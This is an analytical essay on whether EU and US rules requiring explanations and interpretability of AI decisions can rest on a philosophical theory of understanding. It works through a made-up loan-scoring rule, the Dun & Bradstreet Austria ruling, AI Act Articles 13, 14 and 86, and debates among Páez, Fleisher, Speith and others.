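# Grounding AI explanation and interpretability requirements in a theory of human understanding

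## The question and the ideas it needs

An explanation requirement is a law or policy that obliges an organisation to tell someone why or how an AI system reached a decision. Under an interpretability requirement, people must be able to understand the system itself, and a separate explanation is not enough. EU law includes both kinds of requirement. Article 86 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation relies on a high-risk AI system for a decision that seriously affects them. Developers will have to make such systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output (Article 13), and the people who oversee a system must be able to "properly understand" what it can and cannot do (Article 14). In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU also found a right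 to an explanation in the EU's older data protection law.

None of these provisions defines understanding or gives a method for finding out whether anyone has reached it. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make AI systems understandable, but Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, describe the lack of clarity about what it means to understand a system as a roadblock to the field's progress. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on how engineers should specify such systems, still found no uniform definition. Regulators can measure a system's error rate by an agreed procedure, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with a duty like the one in Article 14, where part of what needs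 checking is in a person's mind.

Philosophers and psychologists have theories of understanding, many of which tie it to what a person can do. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) urged the field to start with understanding, the mental state that explanations are meant to produce, and to stop searching blindly for devices that might produce it. It is still unclear whether a theory of understanding can provide the standard that the rules lack.

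### A refused loan

A made-up lender illustrates the problem. It gives an applicant 2 points for every €10,000 of income (pro rata for smaller sums) and 1 point for each year at the current address. For each missed payment, it deducts 5 points if the applicant has lived at that address for under two years, and 3 points otherwise. Anyone with at least 5 points gets the loan. An applicant with an income of €40,000, one year at her address and one missed payment scores 4 points, so the lender refuses her.

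| Her situation | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| As she applied | 8 + 1 - 5 = 4 | Refusal |
| The missed payment was an error in the records | 8 + 1 = 9 | Approval |
| Income of €45,000 | 9 + 1 - 5 = 5 | Approval |
| One more year at the same address | 8 + 2 - 3 = 7 | Approval |

The extra year gives her three more points, one for the year itself and two because it reduces the penalty for the missed payment. This is the only complication in the rule, but it is enough to make some explanations fail.

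### Why people cannot follow a model

A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022) adopts Burrell's 2016 classification of three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy. The lender may treat its rule as a trade secret, as the owners of YouTube's recommendation system and the COMPAS sentencing software do. The second is a lack of technical knowledge. Even if the lender published its rule as a few hundred lines of code, most applicants would not understand it. The third is complexity so great that even the developers cannot follow the model.

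The standard example of complexity is the deep neural network, a model made of many simple calculating units in connected layers. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, whenever the network makes a mistake on its training data, so nobody writes the network's rules. The largest networks already had hundreds of billions of connections years ago. Developers know how each unit works, how the units connect and which procedure set the weights, but in a sense they still do not know why the network does what it does. Fleisher doubts that a full map of the parts would solve this problem. Even if engineers learned which feature of the world each unit tracks, the features might be so intricate that they would look arbitrary to people.

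It matters which kind of opacity a rule addresses, because a remedy for one kind may not work for another. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and plain language helps people who lack the technical background. The toy lender could remove all of its opacity by publishing one honest paragraph about its points rule. If it replaced that rule with a neural network, publishing the network would help nobody, and no short paragraph could describe it accurately.

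A lender can deal with this opacity in two main ways. It can use an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough for people to follow directly, such as a short decision tree or the points rule above. Fleisher cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that for many tasks such models are about as accurate as neural networks. Many developers, however, see a real loss of accuracy in areas like translation and image recognition. The lender can instead keep its opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterward, often by building a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the model does.

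Two forms of explanation are common. A feature attribution shows how much each input pushed the decision one way or the other. For the applicant, it would be income +8, address +1, missed payment -5. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the decision, such as €5,000 more income.

Both are true of her case, but both leave something out. From "address +1" she would naturally infer that another year is worth one more point, when it is worth three. At her income the mistake makes no difference, because either figure gets her to 5 points. But someone with an income of €30,000 and an otherwise identical file scores 2. After another year, that person would expect 3 points and a second refusal, but would actually have 5 points and get the loan. The counterfactual about income doesn't reveal that the lender has a missed payment on file, so an applicant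 who never missed one would not learn that there was anything to dispute.

### From the requirement to its purpose

Langer, Oster and Speith (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, proposed a model of what explanations are for, similar to one that Hoffman and colleagues had proposed in 2018. In both, an explanation method supplies information that is supposed to produce understanding, which is supposed to help satisfy what people want from the system, such as fairness or accountability. If the understanding doesn't help, someone should adapt the method or choose another. Adding a legal requirement at the start gives a chain with four links. The requirement leads to explanatory information, which should produce understanding, which should serve a purpose such as contesting a decision, overseeing a system or auditing it.

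Each step can fail even when the others succeed. The lender might technically comply with the rule but send a useless letter. It might send a good letter that the applicant misreads. Or the applicant might understand exactly what happened but have nobody to complain to.

Researchers also measure at different points along the chain from explanation to performance, so "the explanation worked" can mean different things. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) sorts the options, building on the model of Hoffman and colleagues. An expert with a checklist can judge the explanation itself. A researcher can ask users how satisfied they are, or probe their mental model, their working picture of the system. Kulesza and colleagues tested people's knowledge directly, and Mueller and colleagues asked participants why an AI system might fail. Finally, researchers can measure how well the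 person and the system perform together. A good result at one point is at best weak evidence of a good result at the next. Satisfaction is the most misleading of these measures, because an explanation should raise trust only where the system deserves it.

The last step, from understanding to purpose, has received the least attention. Langer and colleagues complain that it often remains unclear how explanation methods are supposed to get people what they want. They also distinguish between a system's having some desirable property and people's knowing whether it has that property. Understanding mostly gives people the knowledge. A regulator who understands the lender's rule may learn that it is unfair, but the rule stays unfair until somebody changes it. Speith and colleagues point out that human oversight is an exception because understanding is part of oversight, and a person who does not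 understand a system cannot really oversee it.

### Who needs to understand what

Three roles recur in these debates. An affected person is someone, like the applicant, who is subject to a decision that others make with an AI system. A decision-maker decides with the system's advice, like the loan officer who sees the 4 on a screen and signs the letter. Affected people and decision-makers together are the system's users. An auditor checks the whole system on behalf of others. In the example the auditor is a regulator, but an outside evaluator or the lender's own review team would also count.

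What the applicant needs to know depends on what she is trying to do. If she suspects a mistake in the records, she needs to know that the lender counted a missed payment against her and that she would have had 9 points without it. If the record is right and she wants a loan next year, she needs to know that staying at her current address will be enough. She may also wonder why a person who has recently moved should be penalized more for the same missed payment. A list of points can't answer that, because she would need the lender's reason for the rule and some way to judge whether it is a good one.

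The loan officer has to decide when to overrule the score, and reciting the arithmetic won't help much with that. The officer needs to know what the rule leaves out and where it does badly. For instance, a move across the street counts the same as a move across the country, and a forgotten bill counts the same as a bank's own error. An officer who knows these weaknesses well but is shaky on the points might well do the job better than one who mainly knows the points.

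The regulator may not need to understand this particular refusal. Suppose two people each have €40,000 and one missed payment, but one has lived at the current address for a year and the other for two. They score 4 and 7. The regulator needs to know how often such pairs occur, whether recent movers with a missed payment really do default more, and who the recent movers are. If they are mostly young or foreign-born, the address rule may be standing in for age or origin. A refusal letter contains none of this, however clear it is. Speith and colleagues describe the same difference in their hiring example. The rejected applicant has to be able to judge whether a protected characteristic influenced her own result, while the external auditor has to assess statistics for the whole system and predict that its outputs will stay fair.

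So a rule that only demands "understanding" is badly underspecified. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) proposes that anyone who writes such a requirement should state, among other things, its rationale, who should understand what, how deeply they should understand it, and, where assessment is appropriate, what would count as evidence that they do. Article 86 specifies the recipient (the affected person) and the object (the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision). But its only indication of depth is the phrase "clear and meaningful", and it doesn't specify what would count as evidence of understanding.

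### Three claims in one word

The claim that explanation requirements should be "grounded" in a theory of understanding can mean at least three things, and an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for another.

Fleisher defends the defining claim, that "explainable" and "interpretable" mean able to be understood by the relevant people. On his account, a model is interpretable for someone if that person can understand it to a sufficient degree. It is explainable to them if it comes with a method whose output puts them in a position to understand why the system decided as it did. This accounts for how one model can be interpretable to its developer and opaque to an applicant, and it treats secrecy, technical ignorance and complexity as causes of the same lack of understanding. But the definition doesn't specify what degree is sufficient, so a judge could accept it and still not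 know whether the lender's letter was good enough.

The testing claim holds that a theory of understanding can settle, in a way that someone can check, when an explanation is good enough. A crude test for the loan would be to show the applicant several invented applicants and ask which of them the lender would approve. Such a test could be sound even if the defining claim were false. If a statute defined "explanation" as a list of facts that lenders must disclose, the definition would not depend on understanding, but a regulator could still use the test to find out which lists let people predict the lender's decisions. Speith and colleagues largely accept this separation. The philosopher Maya Krishnan regards practical abilities as a consequence of interpretability, not as what it consists in. Speith and colleagues reply that they never set out to say what understanding ultimately is, and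 that they use abilities because they are useful and measurable.

The justifying claim is that the value of understanding is the reason the requirement should exist. This claim could fail even if everyone agreed on the definition and had an excellent test. According to Speith and colleagues, Krishnan holds that people worried about the ethics of opaque systems should pursue fairness and the other goals directly and set aside murky psychological notions. If a regulator could guarantee fair lending and quick, competent appeals without the applicant understanding her score, someone who valued understanding only as a means to those ends would have little reason left to demand it.

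The justifying claim can also be true when the testing claim is false. Fleisher holds that institutions owe people true reasons that they can understand when they refuse them a loan or a job, or take away their freedom. A lender could owe an applicant such reasons even if nobody could reliably check whether she had received them. Some good arguments for the requirement also don't depend on anyone's understanding. A lender that must write down its grounds for every refusal may notice a bad one before it sends the letter, and the applicant benefits from that whether or not she reads the letter.

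## What the law requires people to be able to understand

EU and US law is fairly clear about who should understand an AI decision and what they should understand about it, and sometimes about what that understanding is for, but it gives very little guidance on how well they should understand it.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person get a human to intervene, state her view and contest the outcome. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information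 about the logic involved". The GDPR mentions an "explanation" of a decision only in its preamble, so lawyers argued for years about whether anyone had a right to one.

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) rated her credit standing as too weak. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to tell her about the logic involved. D&B had given her only a score and the information that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to disclose nothing more. In 2019 that court found that CK had been told too little to understand how the score had been produced. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then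 decided that D&B had complied, although D&B had told CK nothing new, and CK sued again.

The second court appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data count the same. The expert said D&B should also disclose the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. She had good reason to check it, because the information D&B gave her showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal apparently rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

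The Viennese judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what "meaningful" requires. The Court found that the GDPR's language versions differ. In Dutch and Portuguese the information has to be useful, in Romanian relevant, and in Spanish and Polish significant, while the English and German words can refer to either how intelligible or how valuable it is. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then reasoned that the right exists mainly to let people state their view on an automated decision and contest it. They can't do that properly unless they are in a position to understand the reasons for the decision, so the Court concluded that they have "a genuine right to an explanation".

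This is an instrumental version of the justifying claim. The Court tied the explanation to the rights it helps people exercise, whereas Fleisher holds that people are owed reasons they can understand. The Court's argument also suggests roughly how much people need to understand, which is enough to contest the decision.

Sending CK the algorithm would not meet the duty, because neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. An organisation also cannot excuse itself by saying that its system is too complicated to explain. The toy lender in the refused-loan example could probably comply by stating its points rule in plain words. A lender with a large neural network has to find an explanation that is both short and true, and the Court did not address what happens if none exists.

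The explanation has to be true. The Court required D&B to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", and to explain any difference between the real profile and the one it had disclosed. So the legal duty includes some degree of fidelity. The Court gave no figure for it and did not discuss post-hoc explanations, which usually match the model only approximately.

Under the English text of the ruling, the description must let a person understand "which of his or her personal data have been used". The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". If the toy lender told its applicant only that it had used her income, address history and payment record, she would know which data it used and almost nothing else. The press release isn't binding, but its version fits the rest of the ruling better, because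 a list of inputs doesn't explain a procedure. The case was in German, so a translator may have left out the extra words.

For credit profiles, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The toy lender's letter about a higher income would arguably qualify, even though it doesn't mention the missed payment. The Court placed checking personal data under a separate part of Article 15, which lets the applicant ask for everything the lender holds on her. She could find the missed payment that way, but she would have to work out for herself that it had mattered.

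An organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or expose other people's data has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow it. Companies therefore cannot refuse to explain just by claiming secrecy, but a judge may end up understanding the decision better than the person it affects. The judge may see the formula and the comparison scores while CK gets a summary that she has to take on trust. The Court did not adopt the expert's idea that she should be able to check the explanation herself, and it left the Viennese judges to decide what D&B had to tell her.

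### Different readers in the AI Act

The AI Act places requirements on people in different roles. The provider develops a system, and the deployer is an organisation, such as a bank, that uses it. The relevant rules cover high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, which include credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

| Provision | Who should understand | What | How well | What for |
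|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 | Authorities and outside assessors | Whether the system meets the high-risk requirements | From documentation in "clear and comprehensive" form | Checking compliance |
| Article 13 | The deployer | The system's output | The system must be "sufficiently transparent" | Appropriate use, and meeting legal duties |
| Article 14 | The people who oversee the system | Its relevant capacities and limitations, and its output | "Properly" and "correctly", as far as "appropriate and proportionate" | Preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and rights |
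| Article 86 | The affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | "Clear and meaningful" explanations | Exercising their rights, according to the preamble |

The opening sentence of Article 13 requires that a system's operation let deployers interpret its output, but most of the article's detail is about documentation. In the European Commission's current text, the instructions for use must give the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect it and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must include information about how the system can explain its output only "where applicable". A developer could therefore argue that an opaque model with thorough instructions is transparent enough. An opponent would reply that such a model doesn't meet the opening requirement, because error rates don't help anyone interpret a particular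 score.

The overseers in Article 14 need a different kind of knowledge. They have to know what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and be able to override or stop it. The European Commission's text also requires that they can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They don't have to follow the calculation. What they need comes close to what the loan officer needed, a sense of what the points rule leaves out. The word "correctly" is useful too, because people can interpret an output wrongly, and an examiner could at least set questions with right and wrong answers. Such questions would be harder to write for "meaningful".

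Authorities get technical documentation under Article 11, which has to cover the system's general logic, the main design choices and their assumptions, and what the system is designed to optimise. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form. Equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documents in "accessible language" through the market surveillance authority. The European Commission's AI Office can order companies to provide access and explanations for the systems it supervises itself, and can appoint outside experts to help. An official who doesn't understand an answer can therefore ask again or bring in somebody who does, a position CK reached only after years of litigation.

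Article 86 is closest to CK's case. According to the European Commission's text, it covers a decision the deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of the system, so it applies even if a human makes the final choice. The decision must affect the person seriously, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already give her the same right.

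The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Court's account of a meaningful explanation carries over to Article 86, because the article also uses the word "meaningful" and also concerns a right to explanation. That seems right. BEUC also wants the explanation to let people spot breaches of the AI Act, such as missing human oversight or poor data, so that they can complain to an authority. This much more ambitious demand would turn a letter about one decision into a report on the whole system, and few loan applicants could judge from it whether anyone had validated the model properly. BEUC's case for official guidelines is stronger. It fears that without them the right will become a formality.

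### Later dates and a weaker duty

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. For the uses in Annex III, it moved the start of the main high-risk rules, including Articles 11, 13 and 14, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The legislators delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market before the rules start to apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that adopts a scoring model in early 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to comply with Article 14.

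The Omnibus neither amended nor postponed Article 86, which is outside the postponed chapter, so on its face the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But it is unsettled whether it has any effect before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until then. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain before that date. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that the list already exists. The exemption for older systems weakens the applicant's position, because its wording covers the whole Act and not only the postponed chapter.

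The GDPR is unchanged for now. The European Parliament and Council kept a clause under which the AI Act generally leaves data protection law as it is, so CK's rights under Articles 15 and 22 stand. But the AI Omnibus is only one part of a larger package, and the consultancy usd, in its guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, expects agreement on the other parts in the first half of 2027. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the package would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. A contract could then justify an automated decision even if a human could have made it. This change alone would not remove the right to an explanation in Article 15.

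A smaller amendment bears more directly on how well people must understand AI. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Now they must take measures "to support the development" of literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes this as a move away from a strict duty to ensure a sufficient, measurable level. The legislators were worried about the burden on companies, especially small ones. But Article 4 had been one of the few provisions in the Act that called for people to reach a level of knowledge, and the legislators removed that level without having defined it.

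### Reasons without a test of comprehension

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to tell applicants why it refused them credit. CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (2022) reported an official reminder that this holds even if an algorithm made the decision. Under Regulation B, the lender's letter, called an adverse action notice, must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. But the lender doesn't have to find out whether the applicant understands the reasons. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the lender doesn't even have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

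The commentary also describes ways to pick the principal reasons from a scoring system. In one, the lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose those people at the toy lender averaged 6 points for income, 2 for address and -2 for missed payments. The refused applicant scored 8, 1 and -5. She was 3 points below the average on missed payments and 1 point below on address, so the notice would name those two factors, in that order.

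Unlike the counterfactual about income, this notice would alert her to a possible error in the records. It would be less helpful for deciding what to do next, because she couldn't learn from "length of residence" that one more year would be enough. It is clearly easier to enforce, since an official can compare the reasons in the letter with the scores without asking how the applicant understood them. That comparison is harder with an opaque model, because the lender may need a post-hoc method to find the principal reasons, and the official then has to ask whether the method represents the model faithfully.

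The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, issued two policy statements on this problem. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022), dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The second (CFPB, 2023) dealt with lenders that use AI. DS News reported that these lenders could not rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms when the listed reasons were not accurate or specific. It also reported that the notices were meant to improve applicants' chances of getting credit in the future and protect them from illegal discrimination. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the regulator withdrew both statements, along with dozens of other documents, on 12 May 2025. The Act and Regulation B are still in force, so lenders still owe applicants specific reasons, but they no longer have the regulator's account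 of what that means for a complex model.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had a broader idea of what people might need. Its 2020 guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, distinguished six types of explanation.

| Type | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in non-technical language |
| Responsibility | Who developed and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review |
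| Data | Which data went into the decision, and how |
| Fairness | What the organisation did to avoid bias and unfair treatment |
| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable and secure the system is |
| Impact | How the system and its decisions may affect the person and society |

Organisations are supposed to choose among these according to the setting and the person. For the refused applicant, the rationale and the data would probably come first, and the fairness explanation would come closest to answering her question about why the rule is harder on people who have recently moved. This list is a better answer to "what should people understand?" than the single word "meaningful". But an organisation could supply all six explanations and still not know whether anyone had understood them.

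### Whose understanding, and how much

The EU provisions all require something that would enable understanding, but none makes compliance depend on whether a particular person actually understood. The GDPR explanation must put people in a position to understand, and under Article 14 the provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled" to understand it. The Court of Justice of the European Union came closest to setting a required level of understanding when it held that an explanation must let the person contest the decision. Applying that standard requires specifying the person, because CK, an average phone customer and a customer with a lawyer might need three quite different letters. The GDPR requires particular care with information for children, but it doesn't otherwise settle whose abilities count.

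This restraint is defensible because a company controls what it writes but not how attentively people read it, and fining it because one customer got confused would be harsh. But the company could test its standard letter on a sample of ordinary readers before sending it out, which none of the texts discussed here requires. Such a test would provide evidence about whether the letter enables understanding, without making the company answerable for every reader.

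The other gap concerns decisions in which a human takes part. Article 15 of the GDPR guarantees information about the logic "at least" for decisions based solely on automated processing. If the toy lender's computer refuses the applicant by itself, she has the same right as CK. If a loan officer sees the 4, thinks about it and signs the refusal, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the guarantee may not cover it. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The ruling helps applicants when the officer simply follows the score, but the guarantee may still not apply when the officer gives the score real but limited weight.

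The applicant would then depend on Article 86, which does cover human decisions. But it applies to fewer kinds of system, and it's unclear what she could demand under it before December 2027. According to an article from the research programme AlgoSoc, Article 86 will probably have limited practical effect, partly because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right. So a lender that adds a human reviewer, which the GDPR treats as a safeguard, may have to explain less to the applicant than a lender that fully automates the decision.

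This can do harm because the reviewer can't always give the missing explanation in person. An officer who sees only a score of 4 on a screen can't tell the applicant where it came from. Article 14 is meant to ensure that such officers can interpret the score correctly, but it does not apply to lenders until December 2027.

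## Understanding as a set of abilities

Suppose the lender tells the applicant only that it refused her because of a missed payment. If she believes the lender, she knows why it refused her. But she can't tell whether the same missed payment would have ruled out someone with a higher income, or whether it will rule her out again next year. Most philosophers of understanding would say that she knows why the lender refused her but doesn't understand why, because she hasn't grasped how the decision depends on the facts in her file. Speith and colleagues note that philosophers usually explain this "grasping" as a set of abilities. If that is right, a regulator could test whether people understand a decision by giving them tasks that require those abilities.

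### Knowing why and understanding why

The philosopher Andrés Páez gives a typical example in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. A man has often heard in the media that greenhouse gases cause global warming, so he knows why the earth is warming. But he can't use this fact to work out what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after an eruption as large as Krakatoa's in 1883.

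Another philosopher, Alison Hills, lists what a person who understands something can do. As Speith and colleagues report, the list includes following someone else's explanation, giving one in your own words and drawing conclusions about similar cases. If the refused applicant understood the decision, she could follow the loan officer's explanation that recent movers lose five points for a missed payment. She could explain this to a friend in her own words, and she could work out that her neighbour, who also missed a payment but has lived next door for six years, lost only three points.

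Stephen Grimm adds the ability to answer counterfactual questions about what would have happened if something had been different. Answering them requires knowing how the parts of a system depend on one another. Philosophers call this objectual understanding because its target is a whole object or subject, such as the New York subway. Grimm argues that understanding why one event happened is the same thing on a smaller scale, though many philosophers treat the two as separate. Páez agrees with Grimm and concludes that understanding an AI system's decision requires some understanding of the model that made it.

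The loan example supports this conclusion. Someone with an income of €30,000 and a file otherwise identical to the refused applicant's would be refused now but approved after another year, only because the penalty for a missed payment is smaller for people who have lived at their address for two years. The lender didn't apply this smaller penalty when it refused the original applicant, so an explanation limited to the steps it took would omit it. It is therefore hard to fully separate the right to an explanation of one decision, as in Article 86 of the AI Act, from the demand that people understand the system.

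*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) quotes Henk de Regt's definition of scientific understanding. On this definition, scientists understand a phenomenon only if they have a consistent explanation of it that fits the evidence and is based on a theory intelligible to them. A theory is intelligible to a scientist who can see its characteristic consequences without calculating them exactly. Someone with this command of the points rule would see at once that a missed payment hurts recent movers most and that a high enough income makes up for it. An applicant who could work out the result only by adding up the points would know the rule, but it would not be intelligible to them in de Regt's sense.

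Fleisher finds wide agreement that understanding also comes in degrees. A climate scientist understands better than a layperson why wildfires have become more frequent, but the layperson can still learn something from an explanation about heat and drought. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) represents these degrees as numbered levels in a formal logic. At level 1, a person has a minimal explanation. At level 2, which is meant to capture everyday understanding, the person also grasps why the explanation works. For the applicant, level 1 might be "because of the missed payment", and level 2 would add that the missed payment lowered her score by five points because she had recently moved. Anyone who reaches a level also meets the lower ones for the same fact.

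Under the rules of Wei's logic, "lightning, arson or a campfire" can explain a forest fire, but this explanation gets a lower grade than one that names the specific cause. A lender whose refusal letter blames "your income, address or payment history" has given an explanation of this lower grade. But Wei leaves open what makes one standard more demanding than another, so anyone who applies the logic has to decide that first.

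### "Understandable AI"

Páez criticizes explainable AI researchers for building tools without a clear idea of what the tools should achieve. They said they wanted explainability, transparency, interpretability or trust, but defined none of these well. An explanation is supposed to make a model understandable to somebody. Páez argues that until researchers know what it means for that person to understand the model, their methods lack a well-defined goal. Without such a goal, nobody can say whether a method that produces a bar chart has worked better than one that produces a list of rules.

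Starting from understanding also widens the choice of tools, because people can understand things without an explanation in words. A mechanical model of the solar system may show why planets sometimes seem to move backward better than a paragraph could. A subway map gets the distances wrong but still helps people find their way. With this approach, researchers also have to consider who will use the tool. Doctors and parole officers will never acquire a computer scientist's expertise, and Páez repeats a complaint that many researchers build explanations for themselves.

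Páez is more sceptical about letting people change a model's inputs and watch the result, because they have to generalise from a few trials. Suppose the lender put its scoring form online. The applicant changes "one year" at her address to "two years" and sees her score rise from 4 to 7. She may conclude that every year is worth three points and expect a score of 10 after three years, when it would be 8. Páez thinks that someone who knows only which inputs go with which outputs is trusting a reliable oracle, and will not know whether the pattern still holds when the population of applicants changes.

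Páez's later paper *Axe the X in XAI* proposes replacing the label "explainable AI" with "understandable AI". It treats success in using what one knows as the mark of understanding, an idea Páez takes from de Regt and from the philosophers Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski. A person who understands a system can say what it would do in other circumstances and how to get a different result. She might also be able to repair the system, build a simplified model of it, or game it. Ylikoski holds that we judge someone's understanding by how well she performs against a set standard, not by guessing what is in her head. If he is right, a regulator doesn't need to know what is in anyone's mind, which makes one of the main obstacles to testing a duty like the one in Article 14 much smaller than it seemed.

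Success in using a system is a loose standard, however. Páez also criticises counterfactual explanations because they tell people how to change the output but not why it changes. Yet an applicant who learns that an income of €45,000 would have been enough, and who then gets a raise and the loan, has used the lender's system successfully. Páez could fairly reply that one success proves little, since the applicant may have no idea what the lender would do with a different file. But then "success" has to mean success over a range of cases, and someone has to choose the range. Páez accepts that there is no single benchmark. De Regt's history of physics illustrates this. Seventeenth-century physicists generally thought that only forces acting by contact were intelligible, but after Newton, action at a distance became the model of intelligibility.

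### Does a list of weights explain anything?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher think that researchers looked for a new concept of explanation when they already had several good ones. Their example is a neural network that rates breast density in mammograms and agreed with expert radiologists 90% of the time in a clinic. They argue that four established accounts of scientific explanation apply to it, and Páez objects to each.

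| Account | What an explanation does | Applied to the network | Páez's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Deduces the event from laws and particular facts | List every weight and the values in the image, then derive the rating | The weights are facts about one network, and laws must be general |
| Inductive-statistical | Makes the event probable, given statistical laws and facts | Use facts about the training to show why the ratings are usually accurate | This concerns overall accuracy and doesn't explain any single rating |
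| Causal-mechanical | Traces the causal processes that led to the event | Follow the signals through the network | The signals are numbers, so talk of causes is only an analogy |
| New mechanist | Identifies the parts and activities that regularly produce the event | Describe the units and layers and what they do | A network has no genuine mechanism above the level of the hardware |

Erasmus and colleagues also argue that an explanation is still an explanation however complex it becomes. A magnet explains why a steel ball rolls across a table. If a physicist adds the friction and the initial distance, the explanation becomes harder to follow, but it still explains why the ball rolls. Likewise, a list of millions of weights can explain a mammogram rating even if nobody can follow it. Complexity reduces understanding, which depends on the reader as well as on the explanation. Erasmus and colleagues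 therefore use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that people can understand better.

Páez replies that this thesis is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever produced the output. If the thesis instead means that someone can always write a true description of what produced the output, Páez says it is false, because nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers. The first objection doesn't apply to Erasmus and colleagues, who also reject the trivial reading and say that they mean explanations people actually give. The second objection seems mistaken. It relies on the fact that training data often fail to single out one set of weights, but a trained network has one particular set, which anybody with the file can read.

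Páez has a stronger point about laws. Carl Hempel, who developed the first two accounts, required laws to be general, and a list of one network's weights is not general. The objection to mechanisms is harder to assess, because a research field, mechanistic interpretability, now tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, urge researchers to look for mechanisms because studying a system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, and they define the field's explanations as causal and mechanistic, among other things. An engineer who changes a weight and sees the output change has some reason to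 call the weight a cause, whatever the signals are made of.

Little of this would matter to a patient, because both sides agree that a list of weights wouldn't help her understand anything. It does matter for the defining claim, which ties both "explainable" and "interpretable" to understanding. If Erasmus and colleagues are right, the claim is roughly true of "interpretable" but false of "explainable", because a network can be explainable and still incomprehensible. The Court of Justice of the EU sided with the defining claim in practice when it ruled that a complex formula on its own would not satisfy CK's right to an explanation. A lawmaker who wants people to understand decisions would still be wise to say so, and not rely on the word "explanation" to imply it.

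### Six abilities

Speith and colleagues reviewed how philosophy, psychology, education, AI and the study of human operators treat understanding, and sorted the abilities they found into six groups. The fields differed on which abilities matter most, but some, such as explaining and generalising, came up repeatedly. The loan questions below are examples of how an examiner might test each group.

| Ability | What it involves | Question about the loan | A good answer |
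|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | Seeing what a piece of information stands for | The officer's screen shows a 4. What does that mean? | The applicant has 4 points, one short of the 5 she needs |
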